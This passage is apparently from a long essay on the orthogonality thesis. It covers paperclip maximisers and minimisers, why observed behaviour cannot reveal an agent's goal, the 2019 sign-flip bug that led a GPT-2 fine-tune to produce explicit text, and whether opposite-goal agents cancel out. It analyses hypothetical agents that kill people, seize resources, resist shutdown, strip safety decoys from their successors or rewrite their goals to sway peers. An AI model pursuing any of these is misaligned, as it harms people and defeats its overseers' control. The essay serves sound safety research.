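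The Gandhi argument gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but it does not make beliefs equally stable. It might seem to, because an agent that believes the sky is green will expect a later self that believes it is blue to be mistaken, and so will refuse to rewrite itself. But an agent that is almost sure the sky is green can also see that it might be wrong, and that a later self would do better to look up and believe what it saw. By its own standards, it should let evidence change its belief. A paperclip maximiser has no comparable reason to let evidence change its goal, since it would not expect a later self with some other goal to make more paperclips.

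The constructive argument does not apply to beliefs either. AIXI works with any reward signal, but nobody knows of an effective design that lets its builder choose what the agent believes 2 + 2 equals.

These replies succeed, and they show why the order of the arguments matters. An agent's beliefs affect every prediction it makes, so a false belief can spoil its plans whatever its goal, whereas a final goal only ranks the outcomes the agent predicts. The replies assume that a mind's beliefs and goals are separate. A utility maximiser is built that way, but the assumption is less clearly true of a mind in which the two developed together.

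### Circular preferences and a dilemma

Geraschenko's test case, circular preferences, is harder than bad arithmetic because it concerns what an agent wants. An agent has circular preferences if, for example, it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Suppose it has a cup of tea and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It pays a penny to swap the tea for water, another to swap the water for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It now has the tea it started with, is three pennies poorer, and is willing to make the same trades again. Few people would call this agent highly intelligent, yet the argument from the size of mind-space supports brilliant agents with circular preferences exactly as well as it supports brilliant paperclip maximisers.

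Yudkowsky agreed that the mind-space argument was too crude to do more than loosen people's intuitions, and said that by the time one reaches the Gandhi argument, the case no longer supports circular preferences. He also asked why this mattered, since a friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible even if we exclude every agent with circular preferences. Geraschenko answered that circular preferences were only an example of something that the size of mind-space supports but that fails for another reason. He argued that if there is one such restriction on the goals of powerful agents, there may be others that nobody has discovered. He thought there were probably theorems establishing such restrictions.

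He argued from this that whether the thesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is anything that our present understanding of intelligence does not rule out, the thesis is probably false, because we will rule out more as that understanding improves. If only the goals that powerful agents can in fact have count, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. Geraschenko worried that people defend the thesis in its "true-but-useless" sense and then, without noticing, rely on it in a sense that is "useful-but-implausible".

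The payment argument offers a way between the two, although Yudkowsky did not use it in his reply. We can count something as a goal only if somebody could pay an agent to pursue it, with a price for each outcome. This excludes circular preferences, because prices are numbers, and no set of numbers can put tea above coffee, coffee above water and water above tea. The exclusion doesn't depend on what powerful agents can want. Making paperclips clearly still counts as a goal. The thesis is then no longer true by definition, because there might be goals that agents can pursue for pay but that no agent could pursue equally well for their own sake. Geraschenko's doubt still applies to strong orthogonality, for which there is less evidence.

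He had also asked whether an arbitrarily powerful agent could want as much phlogiston as possible. Phlogiston is a substance that early chemists believed was released in burning, and it does not exist. If there could be no such agent, he asked why paperclips were different, since a paperclip maximiser might likewise stretch the meaning of "paperclip" once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky did not think the two cases had different answers. The phlogiston case does show that a goal depends on a picture of the world, and that an agent may have to reinterpret its goal when that picture changes. A goal about paperclips is less likely to need reinterpreting, because bent pieces of wire will still exist after any likely revolution in physics.

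Geraschenko agreed that it was unreasonable to expect every powerful AI to arrive at the same goal, but he thought one could reject orthogonality without expecting this. The thesis is useful mainly against people who do expect it. For them, Arbital draws the practical consequences that it is possible to build a nice AI, and also possible to fail and get an AI that will not become nice on its own. Weak orthogonality is enough to show that intelligence does not rule out either outcome. Geraschenko was not persuaded even about the nice AI, and thought a better argument for it was that humanity itself could grow up to have arbitrarily great cognitive power.

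## The paperclip minimiser, an agent with the goal reversed

The paperclip minimiser needs no separate design, because its utility function is Arbital's formula for the maximiser with a minus sign in front:

−U = −(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

The minus sign also reverses the sign of each action's expected value, so an action worth 500 to the maximiser is worth −500 to the minimiser. The two agents therefore rank any list of actions in opposite orders. The minimiser's best conceivable score is zero, for a universe in which no paperclip ever exists. It cannot reach that score because paperclips already exist, but it can try to keep the total from growing.

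### The same forecasts, opposite choices

Suppose both agents use the same forecasting model and can do one of three things. For simplicity, assume every clip lasts equally long, so only the number of clips matters.

| Action | Clips forecast | Maximiser's score | Minimiser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
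| Recycle existing stocks | 50 | 50 | −50 |

The maximiser builds the factory and the minimiser recycles. They agree on what each action would do, so neither could change the other's mind by pointing out a fact about factories or recycling.

Now suppose the model has a flaw. The recycling scheme pays people for every clip they hand in, and the model doesn't account for people making new clips to collect the payment. When the money runs out, two million clips are left over. With the flawed model, the maximiser builds its factory and gets one million clips when it could have had two million by recycling. The minimiser recycles, which is the worst of the three options for it. Correcting the forecast would help both agents. The maximiser would recycle and end up with a million more clips, while the minimiser would do nothing and end up with 1,990,000 fewer.

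A better forecast may help only one of the agents. For example, learning which of two factories would be more productive helps the maximiser but not the minimiser, which would build neither. But accurate information that takes no time or resources to acquire cannot leave either agent worse off on average, since the agent can ignore it and act as before. If learning takes time, the maximiser will probably study factories first and the minimiser will probably study furnaces, so after a year they will know different things. Assuming that they share a forecasting model is therefore a simplification, though both would need to understand metallurgy, markets and people.

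The example adds to the case for orthogonality because the change is so small. The payment argument and the Oracle both need some way to make an existing intelligence pursue paperclips, whereas here a minus sign in the utility function is enough. Anyone who accepts that a brilliant maximiser could be made from a forecasting model and a utility function will find it hard to deny that a brilliant minimiser could be too. The same applies to reversing the goal of a benevolent AI with this design. As with the Oracle, a critic would have to explain why changing the goal should make the forecasts worse. But the example does not show how to build the first agent, and it covers only designs that keep the goal separate from the forecasts.

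### The anti-agent

Armstrong's anti-agent, whose single goal is to thwart another agent, closely resembles the minimiser. He pointed out that vengeful people already behave a little like this, and that a designer would only have to take the tendency to its extreme. Even after its target died, the anti-agent would despoil the target's country, because the target would have wanted it not to.

The minimiser would melt down paperclips even if no maximiser had ever existed, whereas the anti-agent's goal depends on what its target wants. If the target lost interest in paperclips and began maximising staples, the anti-agent would try to minimise staples, while the minimiser would still try to minimise paperclips. Their goals coincide only when the target is a committed paperclip maximiser, because doing as badly as possible by the maximiser's utility function is the same as minimising paperclips.

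An anti-agent also has to find out what its target wants. A vengeful person usually has a good idea, because both people are human and often know each other well. A machine might have to work it out from the target's behaviour. In the same paper, Armstrong used an informal test that counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. The test is sensible, but it relies on an assumption that Armstrong later helped to expose.

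### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

An agent that builds the paperclip factory may want paperclips and plan well, or it may want as few paperclips as possible and have a planner that always picks the action with the lowest score. In the minimiser's column of the table, building the factory has the lowest score, −1,000,000, so the second agent builds it too. Because this agent always does what a competent maximiser would do, an observer can't tell the two apart by their behaviour, however long they watch.

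Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result about human preferences. They call a complete rule for how someone acts in each situation a policy, π. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and here plays the part of the person's goal. The planner p, which includes all the person's skill and all their biases, turns the reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

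p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly can predict everything the person would do, but still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

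Opposite goals are a special case. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would have done with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, as they did at the paperclip factory. This would be a serious problem for a machine that tried to serve people by inferring their preferences from their behaviour. A standard measure of failure is regret, the gap between the best expected result for a person and the result the machine gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible for some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out.

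Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help to decide between (p, R) and (−p, −R). Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Adding two negations turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), so the two are about equally long in any reasonable programming language. They write that "complexity fails to distinguish between a reasonable human reward function and its negative".

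If we prefer simple explanations of a person's behaviour, we may end up with ones that nobody would take seriously. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeed. A third is that they hate everything they do and always fail to avoid it. Each is hardly longer than a bare description of the behaviour. An explanation that people would accept has to be much longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

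The result about opposite goals holds in any reasonable language. Someone could invent a language that encodes the right answer as a single zero, but they would have to know the answer first. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones, and they support this with examples like the one about chocolate and wine.

### The extra assumptions

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. One candidate is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they often make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the perfectly bad planner, but it is too crude for real people, whose mistakes are often systematic. If somebody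 makes the same mistake every week, an observer who relies on this assumption will conclude that they want the result.

People judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share some normative assumptions. They think a few minimal assumptions might be enough, with data supplying the rest, but they do not say which ones.

Looking inside the agent can also help identify its goal. An appendix describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call. She may want to win Bob's money and think he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.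 In this situation the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the code settles the matter only if we also assume that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that. An observer could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, as people would in practice, but interpreting that behaviour requires already assuming that she is fairly good at getting what she wants.

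A brilliant agent that wants paperclips behaves exactly like a perfectly bad planner that hates them. Both make the same million paperclips, so people who live near the factory have little reason to care which description is correct. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about highly intelligent agents, and intelligence here means skill at achieving goals. By that definition the bad planner has no intelligence, so calling an agent intelligent already means choosing between the two descriptions. This is a reply to the objection that there may be no fact about what either agent wants. The bad planner must still forecast as well as the brilliant one, because it always picks the worst action, whereas a merely stupid agent would sometimes pick the right one by accident.

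### The sign error of 2019

A programming error once reversed the goal of a real system, though one far weaker than these imagined agents. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Paid labellers read four possible continuations and chose the happiest. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score new continuations. They then adjusted GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs with high scores more likely. When this worked, GPT-2 might continue a scene at a police station with a constable who smiled at his visitors, his eyes twinkling.

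A model that only chases a high score tends to drift into incoherent text. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would have written a certain sentence once in a million attempts and the new model writes it once in a hundred. The ratio is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is about 9.2, so the penalty for that sentence is about 9.2β. The model can still become more cheerful, but the penalty grows as its writing moves away from ordinary English.

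While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They describe the bug only briefly, but the first flip alone would probably have turned the whole formula into −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards a model for moving away from natural language. The second flip made it −r − β log(π/ρ), so the model was learning to get the lowest possible score for happiness while staying close to ordinary English.

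Ziegler and colleagues had instructed the labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong.

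The model thus still wrote fluent English even though the standard it was trained to meet was reversed. In one respect this is better evidence than the factory example, because GPT-2 is a neural network with no separate utility function to swap. But the error occurred during training, so it shows that one training method can teach opposite kinds of behaviour, not that a single change could reverse a finished system. The goal and the ability were also not fully separate, because the model's fluency depended on a penalty in the same formula as the goal. Reversing the whole formula would probably have ruined that fluency. The model also wrote only 24 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which hardly tests whether planning would survive a reversal.

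### Reversing a goal about human welfare

A reversed paperclip maximiser gets rid of paperclips. It may still be dangerous, depending on what it needs to do this, but it does not care how people feel. An agent whose goal of promoting human welfare was reversed would aim at human misery. Yudkowsky discusses this danger in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

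Suppose a function V captures everything that people value. It gives 100 to a flourishing civilisation, 0 to a universe of paperclips with nobody left alive, and −100 to one in which people are kept alive in torment. An AI that maximises V brings about the first outcome, and a paperclip maximiser brings about the second. An AI that maximises −V would choose the torment, which it scores at 100, over killing everyone, which it scores at 0. An agent can aim at the worst outcome for people only if it has information about what that outcome is. V contains this information, but a utility function about paperclips does not, whichever sign it has.

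Yudkowsky thought it dangerous to give an early AI an explicit copy of human values (V), even a perfect one, unless its builders were absolutely sure they could make the AI pursue it. His reason was that an AI that optimises V is very close in design to one that optimises −V. He also worried that, even without an error, anyone able to extort concessions from the AI could use V to work out the most effective threat, and somebody might carry it out.

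Some sign errors would do less harm. If a system gets a bonus for trying new strategies and an error turns this into a penalty, it will stop experimenting and may become useless. Testers might also notice a complete reversal before anyone used the system, though the OpenAI researchers noticed theirs only after training. Yudkowsky thought the outcome was so bad that even a very small probability of it was worth reducing, but he did not argue that such an error was likely.

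An obvious precaution is to give the AI a decoy by adding a term W to its utility function V, so that U = V + W. W describes something harmless that the AI considers worse than anything else. Yudkowsky's example was a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless number. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone trying to extort something from the AI would also threaten to make these pieces of paper.

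He rejected the idea because the AI would have a reason to remove the decoy. In the Gandhi argument, an agent keeps its goal because a successor without that goal would do less to achieve it. Here, a successor without the goal would do more to achieve it, because those pieces of paper are very unlikely to exist unless the AI's utility function mentions them. An AI that wants to prevent them should therefore leave W out of its successor.

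Arbital also considers a decoy event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once even if W were deleted. W would then have to be weighted carefully, so that it matters enough to distract a reversed AI but not so much that a working one spends all its effort on W. Neither decoy would help if the error reversed only V, because the AI would then maximise −V + W, making people miserable while avoiding the decoy.

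Yudkowsky preferred to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI could be built for limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved, so it would not need a list of horrors to avoid. If its training relied on examples labelled by people, they could use a single label for death and everything worse than death. Reversing the sign of its utility function would then not make it pursue anything worse than paperclips. For the same reason, he thought an early AI should not try to learn human values in general. LessWrong's copy of the entry was last updated in December 2017, nearly two years before OpenAI described its sign error.

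He did not think designers could keep a similar distance from ordinary catastrophes, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. An AI with most simple goals would kill us, but far fewer goals would lead to a fate worse than death, so designers have more room to stay away from those.

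One of the two objections readers of the entry raised was that an AI with no notion of a fate worse than death would be indifferent if it had to choose between such a fate and extinction. It would also have no reason to grant a severely ill person's plea to die. This is a real drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one for an AI that performs limited tasks under supervision.

The other objection was that nobody can learn what people value without also learning what they dislike. For example, to find out whether someone values being free of pain, you have to compare that state with being in pain. The OpenAI case supports this objection. The labellers only picked their favourite of four continuations and never ranked the other three, but the reward model still learned enough about what they disliked for the reversed system to produce it.

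## The objection that maximisers and minimisers cancel out

The symmetry objection starts from the fact that every goal has an opposite, which differs from it only by a minus sign. Nobody seems to have published a full version of the objection about paperclips, so it is fairest to consider the strongest arguments a critic could build on that fact. One argument, about probability, is that if an unknown agent is as likely to be a minimiser as a maximiser, its expected effect on paperclips is zero. Another, about power, is that if both agents exist, they will hold each other in check. A more philosophical argument is that a thoughtful agent would see as much reason to want no paperclips as to want many, and so would do nothing about them. These arguments are easy to confuse because each involves two quantities that add up to zero.

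### Equal odds

Suppose a superintelligent agent cares only about the number of paperclips, and we think it is as likely to be a minimiser as a maximiser. For any given outcome, the two possible agents' utilities add up to zero, so every outcome scores zero when we average over our uncertainty. It does not follow that the agent's effect on the number of paperclips will also average zero.

The mistake is that this averaging holds the outcome fixed, while the two agents would bring about different outcomes. Say the world contains 10¹² paperclips (a trillion) and a maximiser could make another 10²⁰. A minimiser could melt down the whole trillion, but then it would run out of paperclips to destroy. The expected change in the number of clips is

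½ × 10²⁰ − ½ × 10¹² ≈ +5 × 10¹⁹

The critic is right that the number of paperclips is as likely to fall as to rise, but the possible rise is much larger than the possible fall. With the figures above, the expected change would be zero only if the minimiser were a hundred million times as probable as the maximiser. A coin toss that wins you £100 or loses you a penny is a good bet for the same reason.

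The sum leaves out the future clips that a minimiser would prevent people from making. If people would otherwise have made another 10¹⁵, this lowers the expected total by about 5 × 10¹⁴, or one part in a hundred thousand. The effects of the maximiser and the minimiser would balance only if the world was going to contain about 10²⁰ clips anyway, perhaps because another maximiser was already at work.

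The same point holds for any utility function U. Call the outcome that the maximiser of U would bring about a, and the one that its opposite would bring about b. The unknown agent's average score, each agent judging its own work, is

½U(a) + ½(−U(b)) = ½[U(a) − U(b)]

This is zero only if a and b are equally good by the standard of U. For paperclips, that means the number of clips is the same whichever agent we get. The more power the agents have over paperclips, the further apart a and b will be.

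Opposite goals can also require different amounts of work. An agent that wants the world to contain exactly a hundred paperclips has to destroy nearly all of them and guard the rest for ever. An agent with the opposite goal is satisfied with any other number, so it doesn't need to do anything at present.

Most people care much less about paperclips than about what the agent would do to them, and harms do not cancel in this way. Even if a minimiser would melt down every paperclip and harm nobody, while a maximiser would kill everyone, an agent equally likely to be either would still be half as dangerous as a known maximiser. The danger would cancel completely only if the minimiser did people as much good as the maximiser did them harm, and disliking paperclips gives it no reason to do that. If both agents would harm people, for instance because both needed the same resources, the danger would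 be greater than half.

None of this affects the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that such agents can exist. The possibility of a minimiser does not make a maximiser less possible.

### Where even odds would come from

So far the critic has assumed the even odds without argument. The closest thing to an argument for them comes from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which addresses a different question, whether agents with unknown goals would tend to choose similar means. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. A function D gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia, and Gallow treats D as drawn at random under three conditions. First, the expected value of D is the same for every world, μ. Second, for any world, D is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third,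 learning how much Sia likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes another.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, however complicated, Sia is then just as likely to prefer an act A to an act B as to prefer B to A. His proof uses some probability theory, but a shorter argument shows why the result holds. Setting μ to zero changes none of Sia's preferences. Every possible D then has a mirror image, −D, which the conditions make equally probable, and the paperclip maximiser and minimiser are one such pair. Since −D reverses D's ranking of A and B, the two preferences are equally likely overall.

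This cancellation is real, but it doesn't establish everything the critic needs. It makes the agent equally likely to prefer either of two acts, but the acts may differ enormously in their effects, as making 10²⁰ clips differs from melting 10¹². It also doesn't make every act equally likely when there are three or more to choose from. Gallow gives an example with three acts that Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing, although in any pair Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

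The reason is that some acts leave more to chance than others. If an act would almost certainly lead to one particular world, its value to Sia depends on how much Sia likes that world, which might be a great deal or very little. If it might lead to any of a hundred worlds, Sia's likes and dislikes tend to average out, leaving the act with a middling value. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best or the worst of the three. Reversing Sia's desires turns the best act into the worst, so the symmetry guarantees that each act is as likely to be the best as the worst, but not that all three are equally likely to be the best.

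The even odds also depend on how one models ignorance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as probable as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. This treats all outcomes alike, but it does not require a goal to be as probable as its opposite.

A small case shows the difference. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z, and nearly every agent we might meet wants just one of them, scoring it 1 and the other two 0. Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. We offer an agent a choice between X for certain and a coin toss between Y and Z. An agent that wants X takes the certainty, while one that wants Y or Z takes the coin toss, so about two agents in three choose the toss. This fits Tarsney's condition, since no outcome has an advantage over the others.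 (He also gives every other utility function some probability, which is why the agents are "nearly" all of this kind.)

The opposite of an agent that wants only X is an agent that wants only to avoid X and rates Y and Z equally. Among agents that want only to avoid one outcome, about two in three take X for certain, whereas most agents that want only one outcome do not. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that an agent takes X for certain returns to one half, as in Gallow's model. Two reasonable people who know nothing about an agent's goals can therefore disagree about whether it is equally likely to prefer either of two acts.

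The orthogonality thesis does not settle which of them is right either, because it is about which goals are possible, and some possible goals may be much more probable than others. Gallow suggests that if we accept the thesis and create Sia without designing its desires, we should think of ourselves as sampling from all possible desires without favouring any, but the thesis alone does not justify that assumption.

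Gallow himself thinks it is fair to worry that if we train Sia for a particular task, it is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things it might have wanted, but he sets the worry aside for the sake of argument. The worry is serious for paperclips, because a stationery company would train its machine to make them, and few people have any use for a machine that destroys them. A sign error like the one that reversed OpenAI's language model in 2019 could produce a minimiser by accident, but the odds would be even only if such errors were as common as successes.

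### Two agents in one world

A critic might drop the assumption of even odds and suppose instead that both agents exist. One would make paperclips as fast as the other melted them, and neither would threaten the rest of us. Whether this would happen depends partly on whether the two agents could reach an agreement.

Agents whose goals merely differ can often both gain by compromising. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both want the same 1,000 tonnes of steel. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight will destroy 200 tonnes, so each can expect an average of 400 of the remaining 800. If they share the steel equally, each gets 500. Any division that gives each of them more than 400 tonnes is better for both than fighting. They may disagree about the exact division, but neither has any reason to want the steel destroyed.

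A tonne of steel makes about a million clips. If a paperclip minimiser replaces the staple maximiser, it will make none from the steel it controls. The expected number of new clips is then 400 million if the maximiser and minimiser fight, and 500 million if they share the steel equally. Because sharing produces more clips, the maximiser prefers to share and the minimiser prefers to fight. The minimiser doesn't regard the 200 tonnes destroyed in a fight as wasted, because destroyed steel can't become paperclips. The only division acceptable to both gives the maximiser exactly 400 tonnes, which leaves neither better off than fighting.

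This is true of every possible bargain as long as the agents agree about the probabilities. If

E[U | deal] > E[U | no deal]

then multiplying both sides by minus one gives

E[−U | deal] < E[−U | no deal]

If the maximiser expects a deal to raise the number of clips, the minimiser expects the deal to leave it worse off. Complicated terms, side payments and lotteries don't help, because both agents still judge the whole deal by the expected number of clips.

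A maximiser and a minimiser might both support the same plan if they disagree about the facts. In the example of the scheme that paid people for old paperclips, a minimiser with the flawed forecast would expect 50 clips to remain, and a maximiser with the corrected one would expect two million. Both would vote for the scheme, and the minimiser would regret it. A more intelligent minimiser would first try to find out why the maximiser supported the scheme.

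Agents of comparable power might also trade by changing what they want. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found* mentions deals in which each agent partly adopts the other's goals and gets more of what it originally wanted. The paperclip and staple maximisers could both come to want clips and staples equally, and would have nothing to fight about. If the maximiser and the minimiser tried this, their combined utility function would be U − U, which is zero everywhere, so both would stop caring about anything. The maximiser would agree only if it expected two indifferent agents to leave the world with more paperclips than a fight would, and in that case the minimiser would rather fight.

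*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes a more ambitious argument. It describes an environment in which an AI lives among peers and abandons almost all of its original utility function for one that helps it survive, largely by influencing how its peers treat it. A paperclip maximiser might have reason to do this if it lived among staple maximisers or human governments. But it could not get better treatment from a paperclip minimiser this way, because any change that benefited the minimiser would lower the expected number of paperclips, so the maximiser would not make it.

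The two agents cannot usefully blackmail each other either. A blackmailer normally threatens to do something it would rather not do, and demands a ransom for not doing it. But the minimiser already wants to do anything that would hurt the maximiser. The maximiser would agree to a ransom only if that left more clips than the threatened act would, and in that case the minimiser would do better to carry out the act.

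All of this depends on the two agents having exactly opposite goals and no others. If both also had a slight liking for staples, they could both gain by agreeing to make staples from wire too thin for paperclips. Human enemies nearly always share some goal, such as staying alive, so the paperclip agents are a poor model for most human conflicts. Armstrong's anti-agent could not make this bargain with its target, because it would dislike staples as soon as it learned that its target liked them.

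### What a stalemate would do for everyone else

Two powerful agents pushing in opposite directions will leave the number of paperclips unchanged only by luck. In the steel example, the expected result of the fight is 400 million new clips, whereas there might have been none if people had kept the steel for bridges. A maximiser might also outrun a minimiser. If it sent out spacecraft that travelled at close to the speed of light and could make paperclips wherever they landed, a minimiser that set off after them might never catch up.

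People would be in danger even if the two agents were evenly matched. Those who wanted the steel would lose it whichever agent won. Each agent has a reason to take anything that might help it defeat the other, and neither has a reason to spare the people using it.

The stalemate could benefit people if the agents were so evenly matched that human help would decide the contest. Each agent would then have a strong reason to offer people more than the other did, and both would be generous with everything except paperclips, since they value nothing else. People might do well out of this, and might even prefer it to peace between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, which could agree to divide all the steel between them and leave none for anyone else. But the offers would last only while the agents needed help, and either agent might decide that it was easier to stop people from helping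 the other side.

For the two agents to cancel out, they must also exist at about the same time and have about the same power. If each independently has a 10% chance of being built, there is a 1% chance that both will exist and an 18% chance that only one will. When Bostrom described the maximiser in 2003, he thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival, in which case an opponent built later would arrive too late to hold it back.

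### An agent in doubt about paperclips

The cancellation can also take place within a single agent. Imagine one that wants to do whatever is good, and thinks it equally likely that paperclips are good and that they are equally bad. For an action that leads to n paperclips, its expected value is

½n + ½(−n) = 0

If an agent gives equal weight to maximising and minimising paperclips, the two utilities cancel and every action scores zero. The agent then has no reason to build a paperclip factory rather than melt down the world's paperclips. A critic might conclude that any agent intelligent enough to see that its goal is no better justified than the opposite goal would end up in this state.

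But a paperclip maximiser's goal is not a belief that paperclips are good. It might be completely unsure whether they are good, or certain that they are worthless, and still build the factory, because it chooses actions by how many paperclips they lead to. Opinions about the value of paperclips matter to it only when they affect that number. For example, it would want to know if people who thought paperclips were evil were planning to bomb the factory.

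Even an agent that does want to do good would rarely be indifferent. If it thought there was a 51% chance that paperclips were good and a 49% chance that they were equally bad, n clips would be worth

0.51n − 0.49n = 0.02n

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so this agent would rank its actions exactly as a paperclip maximiser does. If the probabilities were 49% to 51% instead, it would rank them as a minimiser does. The indifference also disappears if the two possibilities are equally likely but paperclips would be more bad in one than good in the other.

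An agent with exactly even credences would still care about finding out the truth. Suppose it can build a factory, which leads to 1,000,000 clips, or recycle, which leaves 50. If it has to choose now, either action is worth zero to it. If it could first learn whether paperclips were good, it would build the factory if they were and recycle if they weren't. Its expected score would be

½ × 1,000,000 + ½ × (−50) = 499,975

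It would therefore put a good deal of effort into moral philosophy, and would try not to do anything irreversible in the meantime.

Yudkowsky later recalled making a similar argument in 1997. If life had no meaning, every outcome would be worth zero, so that possibility would drop out of the calculation. He could therefore act as if life had a meaning without knowing what it was, and try to build a superintelligence to find out. His *Coding A Transhuman AI*, an early outline for building such a mind, lists a chapter called "Interim Goal Systems", a title that suggests goals an AI would act on until it found better ones.

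This resembles the symmetry argument, but it weighs possible meanings against the possibility that life has none, rather than a goal against its opposite. The possibility that life has no meaning adds zero to the value of every action, so the other possibilities still determine which action is best. If he had weighed two equally likely and exactly opposite meanings, they would have cancelled out, and the only remaining reason to act would have been to find out which was true.

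A commenter on *Real meaning of life has been found*, a post written to revive Yudkowsky's early view, raised a difficulty that applies here too: why would an agent with no goals carry out the calculation at all? An agent that already has a goal has no more reason than Gandhi had to switch to another, even if it could score higher with the new one. Yudkowsky seems to have since disowned his early writing in general. In a remark quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, he describes anything from before about 2003 as "me as a kid".

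The doubtful agent is a better model for a machine that has to learn its goal from people. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that if the machine began with equal credence in a goal and its exact opposite, watching people would not help it choose between them. It would stay indifferent until its designers supplied a normative assumption.

Geraschenko may have had another idea in mind when he suggested that an agent which understood "things like symmetry" would face further restrictions on its goals, but he did not explain the remark. If he meant that such an agent would drop a goal on seeing that the opposite goal was equally arbitrary, he would need a separate argument about how agents respond to reflection, because the arithmetic does not make a maximiser drop its goal.

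### Possibility and prediction

The symmetry objection does expose a limit of the orthogonality thesis. If we know only that an agent is highly intelligent, the thesis gives us no reason to expect it to maximise paperclips rather than minimise them, or to do either rather than pursue some other goal. We need a further argument to get from "a superintelligence could want anything" to "it will probably want something like paperclips".

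Some writers on the thesis have made this distinction without mentioning minimisers. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says the arguments about possible minds establish a very weak claim, that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. The post calls "orthogonality" a poor name for that claim, partly because the word is not normally a statistical term. *No strong orthogonality from selection pressure*, a LessWrong post, attacks a stronger form of the thesis but accepts theoretical paperclip maximisers and does not try to prove them impossible.

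Predicting an agent's goal requires a further claim about how agents get their goals, which could cover a designer's instructions, the effects of training and the likelihood of mistakes. The view that opposite goals are equally likely is also such a claim, so a critic who relies on it needs to explain what process would produce minimisers as often as maximisers.

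## Whether opposite goals call for the same means

A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser rank all outcomes in opposite order, but both might gather resources and resist shutdown. If so, reversing the goal does not remove the danger, and the symmetry objection offers little reassurance. Whether they would behave alike depends on instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to call for the same means. The informal argument for it is simple and fairly persuasive. Researchers have also tried to prove it, but philosophers disagree about how much the proofs establish.

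### The case for shared means

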